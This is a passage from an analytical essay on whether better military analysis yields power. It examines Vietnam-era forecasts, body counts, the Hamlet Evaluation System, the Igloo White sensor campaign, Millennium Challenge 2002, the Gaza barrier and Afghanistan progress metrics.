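Six of the seven studies were right about the result, and four gave reasons that largely held up. But the studies were not independent. William Bundy's panel based its views on existing estimates, and many of the same people worked on several of the studies. Ford, the CIA's historian, was also one of the pessimists, having drafted estimates, played in SIGMA I and represented the agency on working groups about Vietnam. The analysts' record on another subject would look worse. The final estimate of 1963 was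 badly wrong, and in 1967 the intelligence agencies, under political pressure, agreed on a count of enemy troops that was far too low.

The analysts' score of six out of seven does not prove that they had exceptional foresight. Someone who knew nothing about Vietnam would have got all seven right by predicting that each new American measure would fail to end the war. But the same rule would also have beaten Rostow, Goure and the generals, whose forecasts had far more influence.

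Johnson could not easily have known in 1964 whom to believe. Since 1962 the commanders had been predicting victory within about three years, and by 1964 they were plainly wrong. The Office of National Estimates had warned in 1952 that the French position in Indochina was deteriorating, two years before the French defeat. But it had been wrong about Cuba, and its name was on the optimistic estimate of April 1963. Only insiders knew that the office's first draft had been much more pessimistic. McCone had made the analysts change it, which also damaged their record.

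This evidence best supports the view that institutions determine whether analysis becomes power. Officials buried accurate forecasts, rewarded a misleading study with money and access, and waited until the domino theory was policy before asking whether it was true. Ford's explanation is that the CIA's views were not what decision-makers wanted to hear. But better channels to the president might not have been enough. Johnson himself had doubts about bombing and, if Gelb and Betts are right, knew he was gambling. The analysts were also better at explaining what would fail than at offering him a way out. One exception was William Colby, a CIA official who suggested in November 1964 that the two sides negotiate a settlement like the recent one in Laos.

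Neither Rostow nor the JASON scientists could calculate Hanoi's breaking point, so those who think the world limits what analysis can do are right about that. But nobody needed to know the breaking point to see that the bombing would probably fail.

The record counts most against the idea that better analysis is a general source of power, because the government had good forecasts of the bombing's effects and gained very little from them. Defenders of the idea can cite McNamara, who changed his mind in 1966 when scientists he trusted answered a question he had asked, just after his own policy had failed. But this only stopped the bombing from growing for a few months, and North Vietnam kept fighting.

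## Did the numbers in Vietnam measure what mattered?

While officials in Washington argued about bombing the North, American commanders in the South were fighting a war of attrition, trying to kill or disable enemy soldiers faster than they could be replaced. There was no moving front line to show who was winning, so the army relied heavily on the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported after each fight. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) lists the army's other favourite measures as days of large-unit operations, ammunition expended and the ratio of American to enemy deaths. The air force preferred sorties flown and tons of bombs dropped. Most of these figures record effort, and all of them, like a count of targets hit in Iran, can rise during a war that is going badly.

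At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, the Johnson administration told General Westmoreland that by the end of the year he should be inflicting losses as fast as the communists could put men into the field. Planners used the term "crossover point" for the moment when enemy losses overtake replacements. On 27 April 1967 Westmoreland told the president that his forces had reached it the month before, everywhere except the two northernmost provinces. The Pentagon Papers record Johnson's response: "When we add divisions, can't the enemy add divisions?"

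### The arithmetic of attrition

An army's strength at the end of a year is its strength at the start, plus its new men, minus its losses. The communists got new men by recruiting in the South and by sending troops down from the North, which the Americans called infiltration. The war had passed the crossover point if the communists' losses were larger than recruitment and infiltration combined.

American and allied units reported about 88,000 enemy bodies in 1967. The other figures in this table are round numbers chosen to show how the calculation works.

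| | Every body was a soldier in the counted force | A quarter of the bodies were other people |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers killed | 88,000 | 66,000 |
| Died later or disabled (35 per 100 killed) | 30,800 | 23,100 |
| Captured or defected | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| **Total losses** | **148,800** | **119,100** |
| Infiltrators from the North | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Recruits in the South (3,500 a month) | 42,000 | 42,000 |
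| **Change in strength** | **−16,800** | **+12,900** |

The enemy army is shrinking in the first column and growing in the second, although the fighting is the same in both. With 5,000 recruits a month instead of 3,500, it would be growing slightly in the first column too. Crossover depended on a small difference between large numbers, and nobody knew any of those numbers to within 10%.

Dell and Querubin warn that the body count mixed civilians with insurgents and that units exaggerated it. In 1970 the army's general counsel examined the accusation that the emphasis on body counts encouraged troops to break the rules on when they could fire, and found "a certain inescapable logic" to it. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed the army generals who had held commands in Vietnam. Only 2% of those who replied thought the body count was a valid way to measure progress, and 61% said units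 often inflated it. Only 19% said that soldiers had carefully followed the rules of engagement before the My Lai massacre became public in November 1969. After losing the war, the generals had good reason to blame a statistic they associated with McNamara, but their own headquarters had passed the figures up, so their answers also reflected badly on them.

The enemy had a lot of influence over its own losses, so better counting would not have rescued the strategy. In May 1967 Enthoven sent McNamara an analysis, reproduced in the Pentagon Papers, of who was starting the fights. The communists had fired first in more than 90% of company-sized firefights, and over 80% had begun with a well-organised enemy attack. They could therefore fight less when their losses got too high. Enthoven thought they could probably hold their losses to about 2,000 a week however many Americans arrived. That comes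 to 104,000 a year, while roughly 200,000 young men reached military age in North Vietnam every year.

Enthoven also calculated the best-case result of sending 200,000 more Americans. If enemy losses rose in proportion to American numbers, and the unusually good results of early 1967 continued, the communists would lose about 3,700 men a week, some 400 more than they could replace. At that net loss of 20,800 a year, it would take ten years to wipe out a force of about 208,000. He did not believe losses would rise in proportion, since an enemy who chooses when to fight can avoid the extra troops.

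### The dispute over who counted as the enemy

Attrition also required an estimate of how many enemies there were to begin with, and in 1967 the CIA and MACV could not agree on one. MACV's headquarters in Saigon was telling the press that the communists had about 299,000 people. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, had read captured documents that suggested there were far more part-time guerrillas and village militia. By the summer the CIA was arguing for a total of at least 430,000, and Adams thought it was half a million or more.

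MACV and the CIA disagreed mainly about whether to count the enemy militia. MACV said that militia members were mostly old people, women and teenagers with few weapons, who defended their own villages and should not appear in a list of military forces. The CIA replied that the militia laid many of the mines and booby traps that were killing Americans. Both points were reasonable, but the CIA's totals were uncertain because its analysts had extrapolated from documents that covered only a few provinces.

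But it was inconsistent for MACV to leave the militia out of the enemy's strength while including dead militia in the enemy's losses. If 150,000 losses a year came from a force of 300,000, the enemy was losing half its force annually, and victory was close. If they came from a force of 500,000, it was losing 30%, and many of those lost were villagers whom the communists could replace locally.

The headquarters also had a public-relations reason to resist. In August Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, cabled Washington that the command had been projecting an image of success, and that reporters would draw gloomy conclusions from a higher number. George Carver, who handled Vietnam for the director of the CIA, went to Saigon in September to negotiate. Ford's official history quotes Carver's report that MACV was "stonewalling, obviously under orders", and had in effect been told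 not to let the total exceed 300,000.

Carver then accepted a compromise, and the intelligence agencies published it in a joint estimate in November:

| Group | Agreed estimate |
|---|---|
| Regular troops | 118,000 |
| Supply and administrative troops | 35,000–40,000 |
| Guerrillas | 70,000–90,000 |
| **Military total** | **223,000–248,000** |
| Political organisers, listed separately | 75,000–85,000 |
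| Village militia | No figure |

With the political organisers added back, the low end of the total is 298,000, almost exactly where MACV had wanted it. The Tet offensive began eleven weeks later. The CIA's larger number would have made it much harder to believe that the communists were running out of people, though nobody could have used it to predict when or where they would attack. In 1982 CBS broadcast a documentary accusing Westmoreland of a conspiracy to hide the true figures. He sued, and dropped the case in 1985 before the jury reached a verdict.

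### One hamlet's grade

Pacification needed a different measure from the body count, because its aim was to protect and govern villagers. McNamara asked the CIA for one in October 1966. According to *Computing War Narratives* (Young, 2017), the agency received the request on a Monday, came up with the idea on Wednesday and had McNamara's approval on Friday. The resulting Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) began in January 1967. It covered more than 12,000 hamlets, the small settlements that made up a village, and generated about 90,000 pages of data and reports a month.

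Each month an American adviser in every district filled in a worksheet for each hamlet. According to the National Archives' guide to the surviving files, *List of Scanned Documentation*, the adviser graded 18 items, nine on security and nine on development, from A (5 points) to E (1 point). The items covered such things as enemy attacks, the hamlet's defences, schools, clinics and public works.

In an example from the instructions, the adviser gives a hamlet three As, four Bs and two Cs on security, which make 37 points, and two Cs, four Ds and three Es on development, which make 17. The total is 54. A hamlet needed 81 points for an overall A, 63 for a B, 45 for a C and 27 for a D, so this one is a C. In a typical C hamlet, the Viet Cong had lost military control, but sniping and mining continued on the roads leading in.

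The worksheet went to the provincial capital for review, then to Saigon, where the computer stored it and plotted the letter grade on a map. The data then went to the Pentagon, whose analyses reached the Joint Chiefs and the president. The adviser did not grade hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled, and the computer tallied them as "VC".

A hamlet with those grades reversed, with a good school and clinic but dangerous nights, would also have scored 54, an overall C. Its security grades alone would have averaged a D. Yet the A, B and C hamlets together were roughly those the previous reporting system had called secure. The computer also printed separate grades for security and development, but a reader who looked only at the overall letter could not have told these two hamlets apart.

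### How reliable were the advisers?

The army hired a company, Simulmatics, to check the ratings. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) describes how American teams questioned advisers in 40 districts from August 1967. Separately, students from Saigon University interviewed 543 villagers and 66 local officials in 106 hamlets. The researchers turned the interviews into grades and correlated them with the advisers' own, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

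| Who the advisers were compared with | All items | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The researchers' own judgement | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Villagers | 0.07 | – | – |

Pool and colleagues concluded that HES was "basically sound" for the country as a whole and reasonably reliable for trends in security, but they found the development ratings much less dependable. They said they had tested whether different observers agreed, which is easier than testing whether the observers were right.

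Even the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly half the advisers named village and hamlet chiefs as a source, so when an adviser and a chief gave similar answers, one may have been repeating the other. The researchers based their grades on the same interviews with chiefs and villagers. About 69% of the advisers' overall grades were within one letter of the villagers' grades, but 67% would have been that close by chance, because most hamlets were graded B or C. The villagers were also a poor check, because they could answer questions on only 16 of the system's 35 topics and had good reason to be cautious with strangers from Saigon. The sample included no hamlets graded E or controlled by the Viet Cong, because the interviewers could not safely visit them.

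Advisers knew some hamlets much better than others. Ten of the 17 advisers who had fewer than 40 hamlets to rate visited at least 80% of them, but only one of the six who had 80 or more did. For hamlets they did not visit, advisers depended largely on Vietnamese officials, and they mentioned the district chief more often than any source except their own knowledge.

An adviser was in effect grading his own work, since his job was to help pacify the district. Pool and colleagues found no sign that advisers raised their grades as their tours went on, although advisers' overall grades were more optimistic than anyone else's. The researchers still urged the army to judge advisers on candour and accuracy instead of progress, and to stop requiring them to justify changes in their ratings. David Donovan, a former adviser, wrote in a memoir that his colleagues rushed the forms or handed them to subordinates,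 and raised the scores over time to feign progress. Dell and Querubin doubt that his experience was typical, because scores tended to get worse in the later data they studied.

Refugees distorted the results even when every adviser was honest. Officials often quoted the share of the population living in secure hamlets. Suppose a district has 10,000 people, half in secure hamlets and half in contested ones. If bombing drives 2,000 people from the contested hamlets into the secure ones, the secure share rises from 50% to 70%, although no hamlet has become safer. Some officers wanted to displace people in this way. One told the reporter R. W. Apple that the best way to deprive the guerrillas of support was to blast villages so that the peasants would "come into our refugee camps". Dell and Querubin found that bombing caused little migration in the early 1970s, so refugees are a better explanation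 for some of the progress in earlier years than for progress in that period.

### Taking the judgement out of the form

The Pentagon concluded that advisers were applying different standards and introduced a new version of HES, which ran as a pilot in 1969. Advisers now answered 169 factual questions, some monthly and others quarterly. They included whether the local market sold bicycle tires, kerosene and aluminium pots, and how often villagers saw government films. The computer then calculated the grade using Bayes's rule, a formula for revising probabilities in light of new evidence.

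Dell and Querubin reconstructed the procedure, which grouped most of the questions into 19 topics:

1. For each topic, the computer started by assuming that a hamlet was equally likely to be an A, B, C, D or E.
2. For each answer, it looked up how likely a hamlet of each class was to give that answer, and multiplied.
3. It rescaled the results so that the five probabilities added up to 1.
4. It gave an A 5 points and an E 1 point, worked out the average score, and rounded it to the nearest whole number.
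5. It combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one grade for the hamlet.

This example uses a topic with only two questions and invented probabilities. The adviser reports that no enemy troops entered the hamlet that month and that the hamlet chief sleeps there "sometimes".

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
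| Chance of "no enemy troops" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability after the first answer | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Chance of "sometimes" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability after both answers | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

After the first answer, the average score is 3.80, which rounds to 4, a B. The answer about the chief's habits lowers it to 3.47, which rounds to 3, a C. If the chance of "sometimes" in a B hamlet were 0.4 in the table instead of 0.3, the score would be 3.52 and the hamlet would stay a B.

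The real probabilities were not much better founded than these. The designers got at least some of them from a survey of officers in the field, who were told at the start that they would help to design "a Bayesian processor". The officers' answers varied widely, so the designers threw out the most extreme and averaged the rest. The new system was much more consistent than the old one, because the same answers now produced the same grade everywhere. But it still depended on officers' opinions about what a secure hamlet looked like.

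### The experiment hidden in the rounding

The computer rounded the scores and printed only whole numbers. Two hamlets that scored 3.49 and 3.51 on one topic were practically identical, but rounding could give them different overall grades. Air force planners used the grade, among other information, to decide where to send strikes each week, so they were more likely to bomb the hamlet just below the rounding threshold than the one just above it.

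The economists Dell and Querubin realised that this had created a natural experiment. It is usually hard to tell whether bombing strengthens insurgents, because air forces bomb places where insurgents are already strong. Here, for hamlets with scores near the line, the side they fell on was close to random. Dell and Querubin recovered the answers from data tapes and found the probability tables among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington. They used these to recalculate the hidden scores and compare hamlets on either side of the line.

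In the quarter after a rating, hamlets had air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas in an average of 28% of months. The share was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a line than for those just above one. Hamlets just below a line also became about 3.6 points less likely to belong to the more secure group. Dividing 3.6 by 5.4 implies that going from no strikes to strikes every month would lower a hamlet's chance of being in that group by about 67 points. Strikes at the average rate would lower it by about 19 points.

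Over the rest of the American war, the estimated effects of average bombing, compared with none, were:

| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad | +27 |
| The Viet Cong's political organisation was active | +25 |
| The Viet Cong attacked local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| The local government collected taxes | −25 |
| Children had access to a primary school | −16 |
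| Households took part in non-communist civic groups | −13 |

These numbers are imprecise, with a margin of error on the Viet Cong's political organisation that runs from about 6 to 45 points. The central estimate would also mean that the organisation was almost never active in unbombed hamlets, which is hard to believe. The direction of the effect is much better established. Hamlets on either side of the line had been similar before the ratings came out, and ground troops did not treat them differently afterwards. During the 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated the scores but nobody sent them to the planners, falling below a line made no difference to the bombing. Military records and opinion surveys, which the Americans collected separately from HES, showed a similar pattern.

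The results apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of a low grade. Planners would have bombed an important target regardless of its grade if they had detailed information about it, and the study cannot measure what those strikes achieved. But more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not made in response to current intelligence about the enemy, so bombing with little specific information was common.

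*Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) had earlier reached the same conclusion using different methods. It used records on more than 10,000 hamlets and found that more heavily bombed hamlets were more likely to come under Viet Cong control in the following months. One of its methods used a hamlet's earlier level of Viet Cong control to predict where bombs would fall. Dell and Querubin object that earlier control could also affect later control directly, which would bias the result. Their own comparison avoids this problem, and the agreement between the two studies makes the finding more convincing.

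Bombardment does not always have this effect. The political scientist Jason Lyall found that Russian shelling of Chechen villages reduced insurgent attacks. Kocher and colleagues suggest that Chechen fighters were local and easier for their neighbours to influence, whereas the Viet Cong had a national hierarchy behind them. They also point out that Lyall counted attacks, while they measured control. The two measures can differ because insurgents who completely control a village have no need to attack anyone there.

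*The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2009) used data from the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) to show how violence varied with control of the hamlets. The Viet Cong did most of their targeted killing where their control was strong but incomplete. American and South Vietnamese forces did most of their indiscriminate killing where the Viet Cong were strongest, and the most evenly contested hamlets had less violence. A falling number of incidents could therefore mean that the government was winning a district or that it had already lost it. To tell which, an official would have had to check who controlled the hamlets, which HES recorded every month.

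### Could anyone have found this at the time?

The ratings made the bombing worse because planners used them to choose targets. Each strike tended to make a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next rating and made another strike more likely.

Some of the analysis would have been difficult in 1970. Psychologists had published the method of comparing cases on either side of a cut-off ten years earlier, but the unrounded scores were never on paper, and few people in Saigon would have thought to recalculate them. A much simpler method was available, an ordinary statistical comparison of more and less heavily bombed hamlets that allowed for their other characteristics, and Dell and Querubin report that it gives similar results. An analyst who checked whether bombed hamlets improved in the next quarter would have found that they usually got worse. Generals could have objected that bombs naturally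 fell in bad areas, but the pattern was reason enough to investigate.

Dell and Querubin also compared neighbouring hamlets on either side of the boundary between the Marines' region and the army's, which required no knowledge of the algorithm. The Marines commanded the northernmost region of South Vietnam, where many of their small units lived in villages, trained local militia and built schools. The army, in the region to the south, relied more on firepower. Hamlets just on the Marines' side suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, and their people had a better opinion of the Americans and of their own government. The two services differed in other ways, so their tactics may not explain all of this. But the difference was striking, and staff officers had the data to notice it during the war.

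In 1970 Komer, who had run the pacification programme, called Vietnam the "least solidly analyzed conflict in living memory" and suggested that it might be left to academics to make full use of the HES data. His view supports Enthoven's complaint that there was too little analysis. The historian Gregory Daddis similarly blames an overreliance on summary statistics, with too little thought about what they implied for policy. The data were almost lost, and many of the tapes survived only because a court case involving IBM required the company to hand them over.

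Even if used perfectly, HES would have missed much of what mattered. It measured who controlled the countryside, and by the early 1970s only about 3% of its monthly hamlet reports showed full Viet Cong control. The North Vietnamese army won the war in 1975 by defeating the South's army, and none of the 169 questions in HES covered that army's willingness to keep fighting without American help.

### When a measure becomes a target

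In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to almost any target, usually in the form "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The body count was an unreliable measure in Vietnam. Enemy deaths are probably a rough sign of progress in battles between regular armies. But once officers' reputations depended on the count, units could raise it by fighting harder, by exaggerating, or by counting dead civilians as guerrillas, and the last two were easier. Air force claims of trucks destroyed on the supply routes through Laos could be exaggerated in a similar way.

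The later version of HES was partly protected against manipulation because the probability tables were secret, so an adviser who wanted a B for his hamlet did not know which answers would earn it. Dell and Querubin checked whether suspiciously many hamlets had scored just above a grade cutoff and found no sign of it. An adviser could still have made all his answers slightly more favorable, which their test would not detect. But producing a particular grade would have been harder than adding ten bodies to a report.

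Secrecy protects a measure only from manipulation by the people who fill in the form. It does not stop a headquarters from choosing which results to publish, as MACV did with the enemy's strength, or make a poor measure useful. Even if every unit had counted bodies honestly, the total would not have shown whether Hanoi would give up.

### Afghanistan

American commanders met the same problems in Afghanistan, where they fought Taliban insurgents from 2001 to 2021. For years the international force used the number of enemy attacks as a measure of progress. In February 2013 it admitted that it had mistakenly reported a 7% fall for 2012, when attacks had not fallen. Soon afterwards it stopped publishing the figures. Even correct figures would have been hard to interpret, given what Kalyvas and Kocher found about quiet hamlets in Vietnam.

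The command in Afghanistan later graded each of the country's 407 districts on a five-step scale from government control to insurgent control. The share of districts under the government's control or influence fell from 72% in November 2015 to 54% in October 2018. The command then stopped making the assessments, saying they were of limited value for its decisions. The trend had correctly pointed towards the government's collapse in August 2021, and nobody replaced the assessments with a better measure.

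A system like HES would probably have served the Americans better in Afghanistan. Young notes, citing Ben Connable of RAND, that people still regard it as the "gold standard" for measuring a counterinsurgency. An Afghan district averaged about 80,000 people, and a South Vietnamese hamlet about 1,400, so a single grade for a district could hide the fact that the government held the district capital while the Taliban ran the countryside. HES also used the same questions month after month. With records like that, analysts could have compared villages before and after night raids, air strikes or new roads, and told commanders which were helping.

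An Afghan version of HES would have been expensive and dangerous to run. HES depended on American advisers living in more than 200 districts, and by 2015 there were too few foreign troops in Afghanistan for a similar system. Afghan officials could have filled in the forms, as South Vietnamese officials did after the Americans left, but they would have had even stronger reasons to report good news. In the summer of 2021 many Afghan soldiers surrendered or went home without a fight, often after local deals with the Taliban. A monthly questionnaire about villages might have shown the Taliban's advance much earlier, but it would have needed very different questions to show that the army would stop fighting.

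## Can an opponent cancel an analytical advantage?

In South Vietnam the communists could hold down their losses by choosing when to fight. But they needed a constant flow of supplies down the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through southern Laos. The United States could not send large ground forces there because Laos was officially neutral. The JASON scientists, who had judged in 1966 that the bombing of the North was a failure, proposed watching the trail with electronic sensors and bombing whatever the sensors detected. The Air Force ran the resulting system, Igloo White, from late 1967 until the end of 1972.

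### From sensor to strike

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes how the system worked:

1. Aircraft dropped some 20,000 battery-powered sensors, most of which picked up either sound or vibrations in the ground. Crews dropped them in strings of five or six so that at least three would survive. The batteries lasted a few weeks, after which someone had to fly back and drop more.
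2. The signals were too weak to reach the computers in Thailand, so an aircraft circled day and night to relay them, at first with a crew of 17 or 18.
3. At Nakhon Phanom air base, a staff of about 400 used two of the most powerful IBM computers then available to match each signal to a map of the trail. If two sensors 500 metres apart went off two minutes apart, for example, a truck was probably moving at 15 kilometres an hour, and analysts could predict where it would be next.
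4. Controllers sent aircraft to that place, sometimes within five minutes. Nobody could see the trucks, so the crews bombed the whole area.

An Air Force officer said in 1971, "We wire the Ho Chi Minh Trail like a drugstore pinball machine." The Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to pick priority targets in Iran in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven is a far more capable version of the third step.

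McNamara had expected his whole barrier against infiltration to cost about $1 billion. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, the official Air Force history, puts the setup cost of the system in Laos alone at just over $2 billion, including laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft. He gives the running cost as about $200 million a year, but elsewhere puts total operating costs at $2 billion or more, about twice what five years at that rate would come to.

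### Counting trucks

The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 6,000 trucks in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and about 20,000 in 1970–71. The final season brought the total to 46,000. Analysts had little except lists of explosions to check these claims against. Staff of a Senate subcommittee reported in 1971 that even Air Force officers usually discounted the claims by about 30%, and that the latest year's figure was larger than the number of trucks the American embassy believed North Vietnam had. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted them by 75%. These discounts would reduce the total to about 32,000 and 11,500 respectively.

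North Vietnam's truck imports are a rough check on the Air Force's claims. The country acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, or under 18,000 in all, while the Air Force claimed to have hit 36,000 over roughly the same period. Both figures could be right only if many of the trucks were already in the country or were repaired and returned to the road. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, counted only the trucks listed as destroyed and found that they roughly matched imports. He thinks this is reason enough not to dismiss the claims. But imports are an unreliable guide to losses. Hanoi ordered many more trucks in 1971, and Nalty thinks it was probably preparing for its 1972 offensive, since most of the Soviet trucks arrived well before the attack.

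It is even less clear how many of these trucks the sensors helped to find. The most effective aircraft against trucks, AC-130 gunships, mostly found their own targets. General Alton Slay, who directed operations for the Air Force command in Vietnam, doubted anyone could prove that bombing convoys at night from sensor signals had destroyed a single truck.

The Air Force also counted the wrong thing, because the war in the South depended on how much cargo arrived. The Pentagon analyst Thomas Thayer estimated that only about 5% of North Vietnam's imports started down the trail and that more than two-thirds of this got through. If better bombing had cut the share that arrived from two-thirds to half, Hanoi could have delivered the same amount by sending 6.7% of its imports instead of 5%, provided it had the trucks and drivers.

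### How the supplies kept moving

Even at the peak of the bombing, the North Vietnamese built one or two miles of new road a day. The trail may eventually have had 12,000 miles of roads and paths. The Americans never found many of them, so they had no sensors on those. Work crews hid the roads under cut branches and repaired them after raids. Anti-aircraft gunners shot down more than 150 aircraft in four dry seasons and forced others to fly higher, where their crews had more trouble finding targets.

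The North Vietnamese also learned American routines. One American colonel complained that aircraft bombed the same choke points at about the same time every dry season, so the enemy knew where to put its repair crews and guns. Daytime patrols went home in the late afternoon, when the ground crews changed shifts, and convoys drove in the gap before the night patrols arrived.

Most of this was easy for Hanoi to sustain. Its allies replaced the trucks, and drivers abandoned their vehicles when they had to, which saved their lives and preserved their knowledge of the roads. Trail workers suffered terribly, but Nalty concludes that their losses never stopped the supplies or changed the government's mind.

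From January 1972 the sensors recorded far fewer trucks. On 30 March North Vietnam invaded the South, using tanks that had come down the trail undetected. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst, told his commander that the estimates had been wrong because the sensors covered only the roads the Americans knew about. A falling count could have meant that the bombing was working, that traffic had moved to other roads, or that the supplies had already arrived.

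Some officers thought the campaign had achieved more than this suggests. General William Momyer, who had led the Air Force command in Vietnam, believed it had limited the number of troops Hanoi could support in the South. Colonel Herman Gilster, who had analysed the war for the Air Force, suggested that Hanoi might have invaded because its stocks were running down. If he was right, the bombing did deplete Hanoi's supplies, but it led the North to attack rather than give up.

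### The fleet that sank on paper

In the summer of 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise to test whether better information would let American forces defeat an enemy quickly. It cost $250 million, involved over 13,500 people, and combined live forces with computer simulations. The American side had a database that described the enemy's politics, economy and armed forces as one connected system. Its planners were supposed to use the database to choose military or non-military actions that would produce the reactions they wanted.

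Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy in the Millennium Challenge 2002 war game, playing a rogue force in a Gulf state in 2007. His report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), describes what happened. The Pentagon kept it secret until 2024, when it released parts in response to a request made eleven years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

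Van Riper knew the Americans could intercept his communications, so he sent his most sensitive messages by courier and gave his officers general orders they could carry out without asking him. When the Americans gathered forces in the Gulf, gave him a deadline and ignored his offers to talk, he decided to strike first. According to Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, missiles from commercial ships and aircraft keeping radio silence overwhelmed the fleet's defences. Nineteen ships, including the aircraft carrier, sank within ten minutes.

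The American side had enough information to expect something like this. An assessment dated 15 July described Van Riper's forces training to hit an important ship with missiles from the sea and the air at almost the same time. The database also covered his unusual way of commanding. But the American planners assumed that if they destroyed his communications network, he would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which they could intercept.

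The exercise's controllers ruled that the attack had sunk only four ships, none of them a major warship. Van Riper wrote that they had reached this number by working backwards from the smallest force the Americans needed to carry on. From 29 July the controllers gave his staff direct instructions, ordering air defence units to switch on their radars so that the Americans could bomb them, and the troops on two disputed islands to surrender. They refused to let him use chemical weapons. Later, when American surveillance could not find the enemy commander, they scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August.

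General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, defended these decisions in a briefing that September, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He called the event an experiment that had to complete a list of tests in a fixed time. For instance, he had some transport aircraft for only 36 hours and could not keep live troops waiting while simulated chemicals cleared.

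He also had good reasons to distrust the simulated sinking of the fleet. The real ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the computers moved the simulated ships to match, putting the fleet within sight of the shore instead of far out at sea. His staff had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic. A naval expert corrected a different fault, in how the computers modelled American missiles. This saved only one ship, but he left the fleet close to shore. Other errors helped the Americans, who fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than they could have owned by 2007.

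The exercise is therefore a poor basis for predicting how many ships a real attack would sink. It is better evidence about the planners, who expected Van Riper to act as they would have. Refloating the fleet was reasonable, since thousands of people were waiting to train, but with the enemy's moves scripted, the later stages could not test whether the Americans could predict them. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the results in advance, but he judged that neither the database nor the method of planning by predicted reactions was ready for use.

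### The Gaza barrier

Israel finished a new barrier around the Gaza Strip in December 2021. It was about 65 kilometres long and had a high steel fence, an underground wall to block tunnels, radar, cameras and remotely operated guns. Soldiers watched the cameras round the clock, and Israeli intelligence agencies listened to communications inside Gaza. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, and allied groups began an attack by disabling many of the cameras and guns. They broke through the barrier in dozens of places, and Israel had too few soldiers behind the fence to stop them. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

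Israeli officials had a copy of the plan for more than a year before the attack. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that the document, about 40 pages long, described an attack very much like the real one. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence agency warned that a Hamas training exercise closely followed the plan. A colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Some soldiers who watched the border cameras had also reported unusual training near the fence, and later said their superiors had ignored them.

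The Israeli military's own inquiries, published in February 2025, found that commanders had believed Hamas wanted to keep governing Gaza and did not want a full-scale war. Planners had expected Hamas to cross the border at about eight points at worst, but it had prepared more than 60 routes. On the night before the attack, officers noticed warning signs, including fighters' phones switching to Israeli networks, but did not put the border on full alert. In November 2025 a panel of retired officers found several of the inquiries inadequate and concluded that the military had held information good enough to support a warning.

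Some evidence supported the commanders' belief. Hamas had largely stayed out of Israel's fighting with another armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in August 2022 and May 2023. But an organisation preparing a surprise attack would have done the same as one that wanted peace for the time being. More surveillance of Hamas could not have shown which explanation was right unless someone also looked for evidence of a planned attack, and the analyst who did look had found it.

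### Why the forecasts stopped working

An opponent may change its behaviour because someone has predicted it. The Air Force put its sensors on the roads it knew, the American planners in 2002 relied on the enemy using phones, and Israeli commanders relied on Hamas's past restraint. Each forecast depended on behaviour that the other side could change and had a strong reason to change. Similarly, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical model of how people behaved under one government policy may fail under another, because people adjust to the new policy.

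How much an opponent gains by adapting depends partly on who reacts faster. Suppose the Americans destroy 30% of the trucks on any road they have found and none on the others. They take *f* weeks to find each new road, and the North Vietnamese take *s* weeks to move their traffic off it. On average, the North Vietnamese lose 30% × *s*/(*s* + *f*) of their trucks. The times in this table are invented.

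| Weeks to find a road (*f*) | Weeks to leave it (*s*) | Average share of trucks lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 15% |
| 1 | 4 | 24% |

The bombs are equally accurate in every row. Adapting reduces the losses but doesn't end them, and better analysis still helps if it finds the new road sooner. This partly supports the view that analysis brings power, but only if analysts revise their forecasts as fast as the enemy changes its behaviour. Against both Van Riper and Hamas, part of the failure was institutional, because some people on the stronger side had information that contradicted the forecast, but the decision-makers kept the forecast.

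### When adapting was not enough

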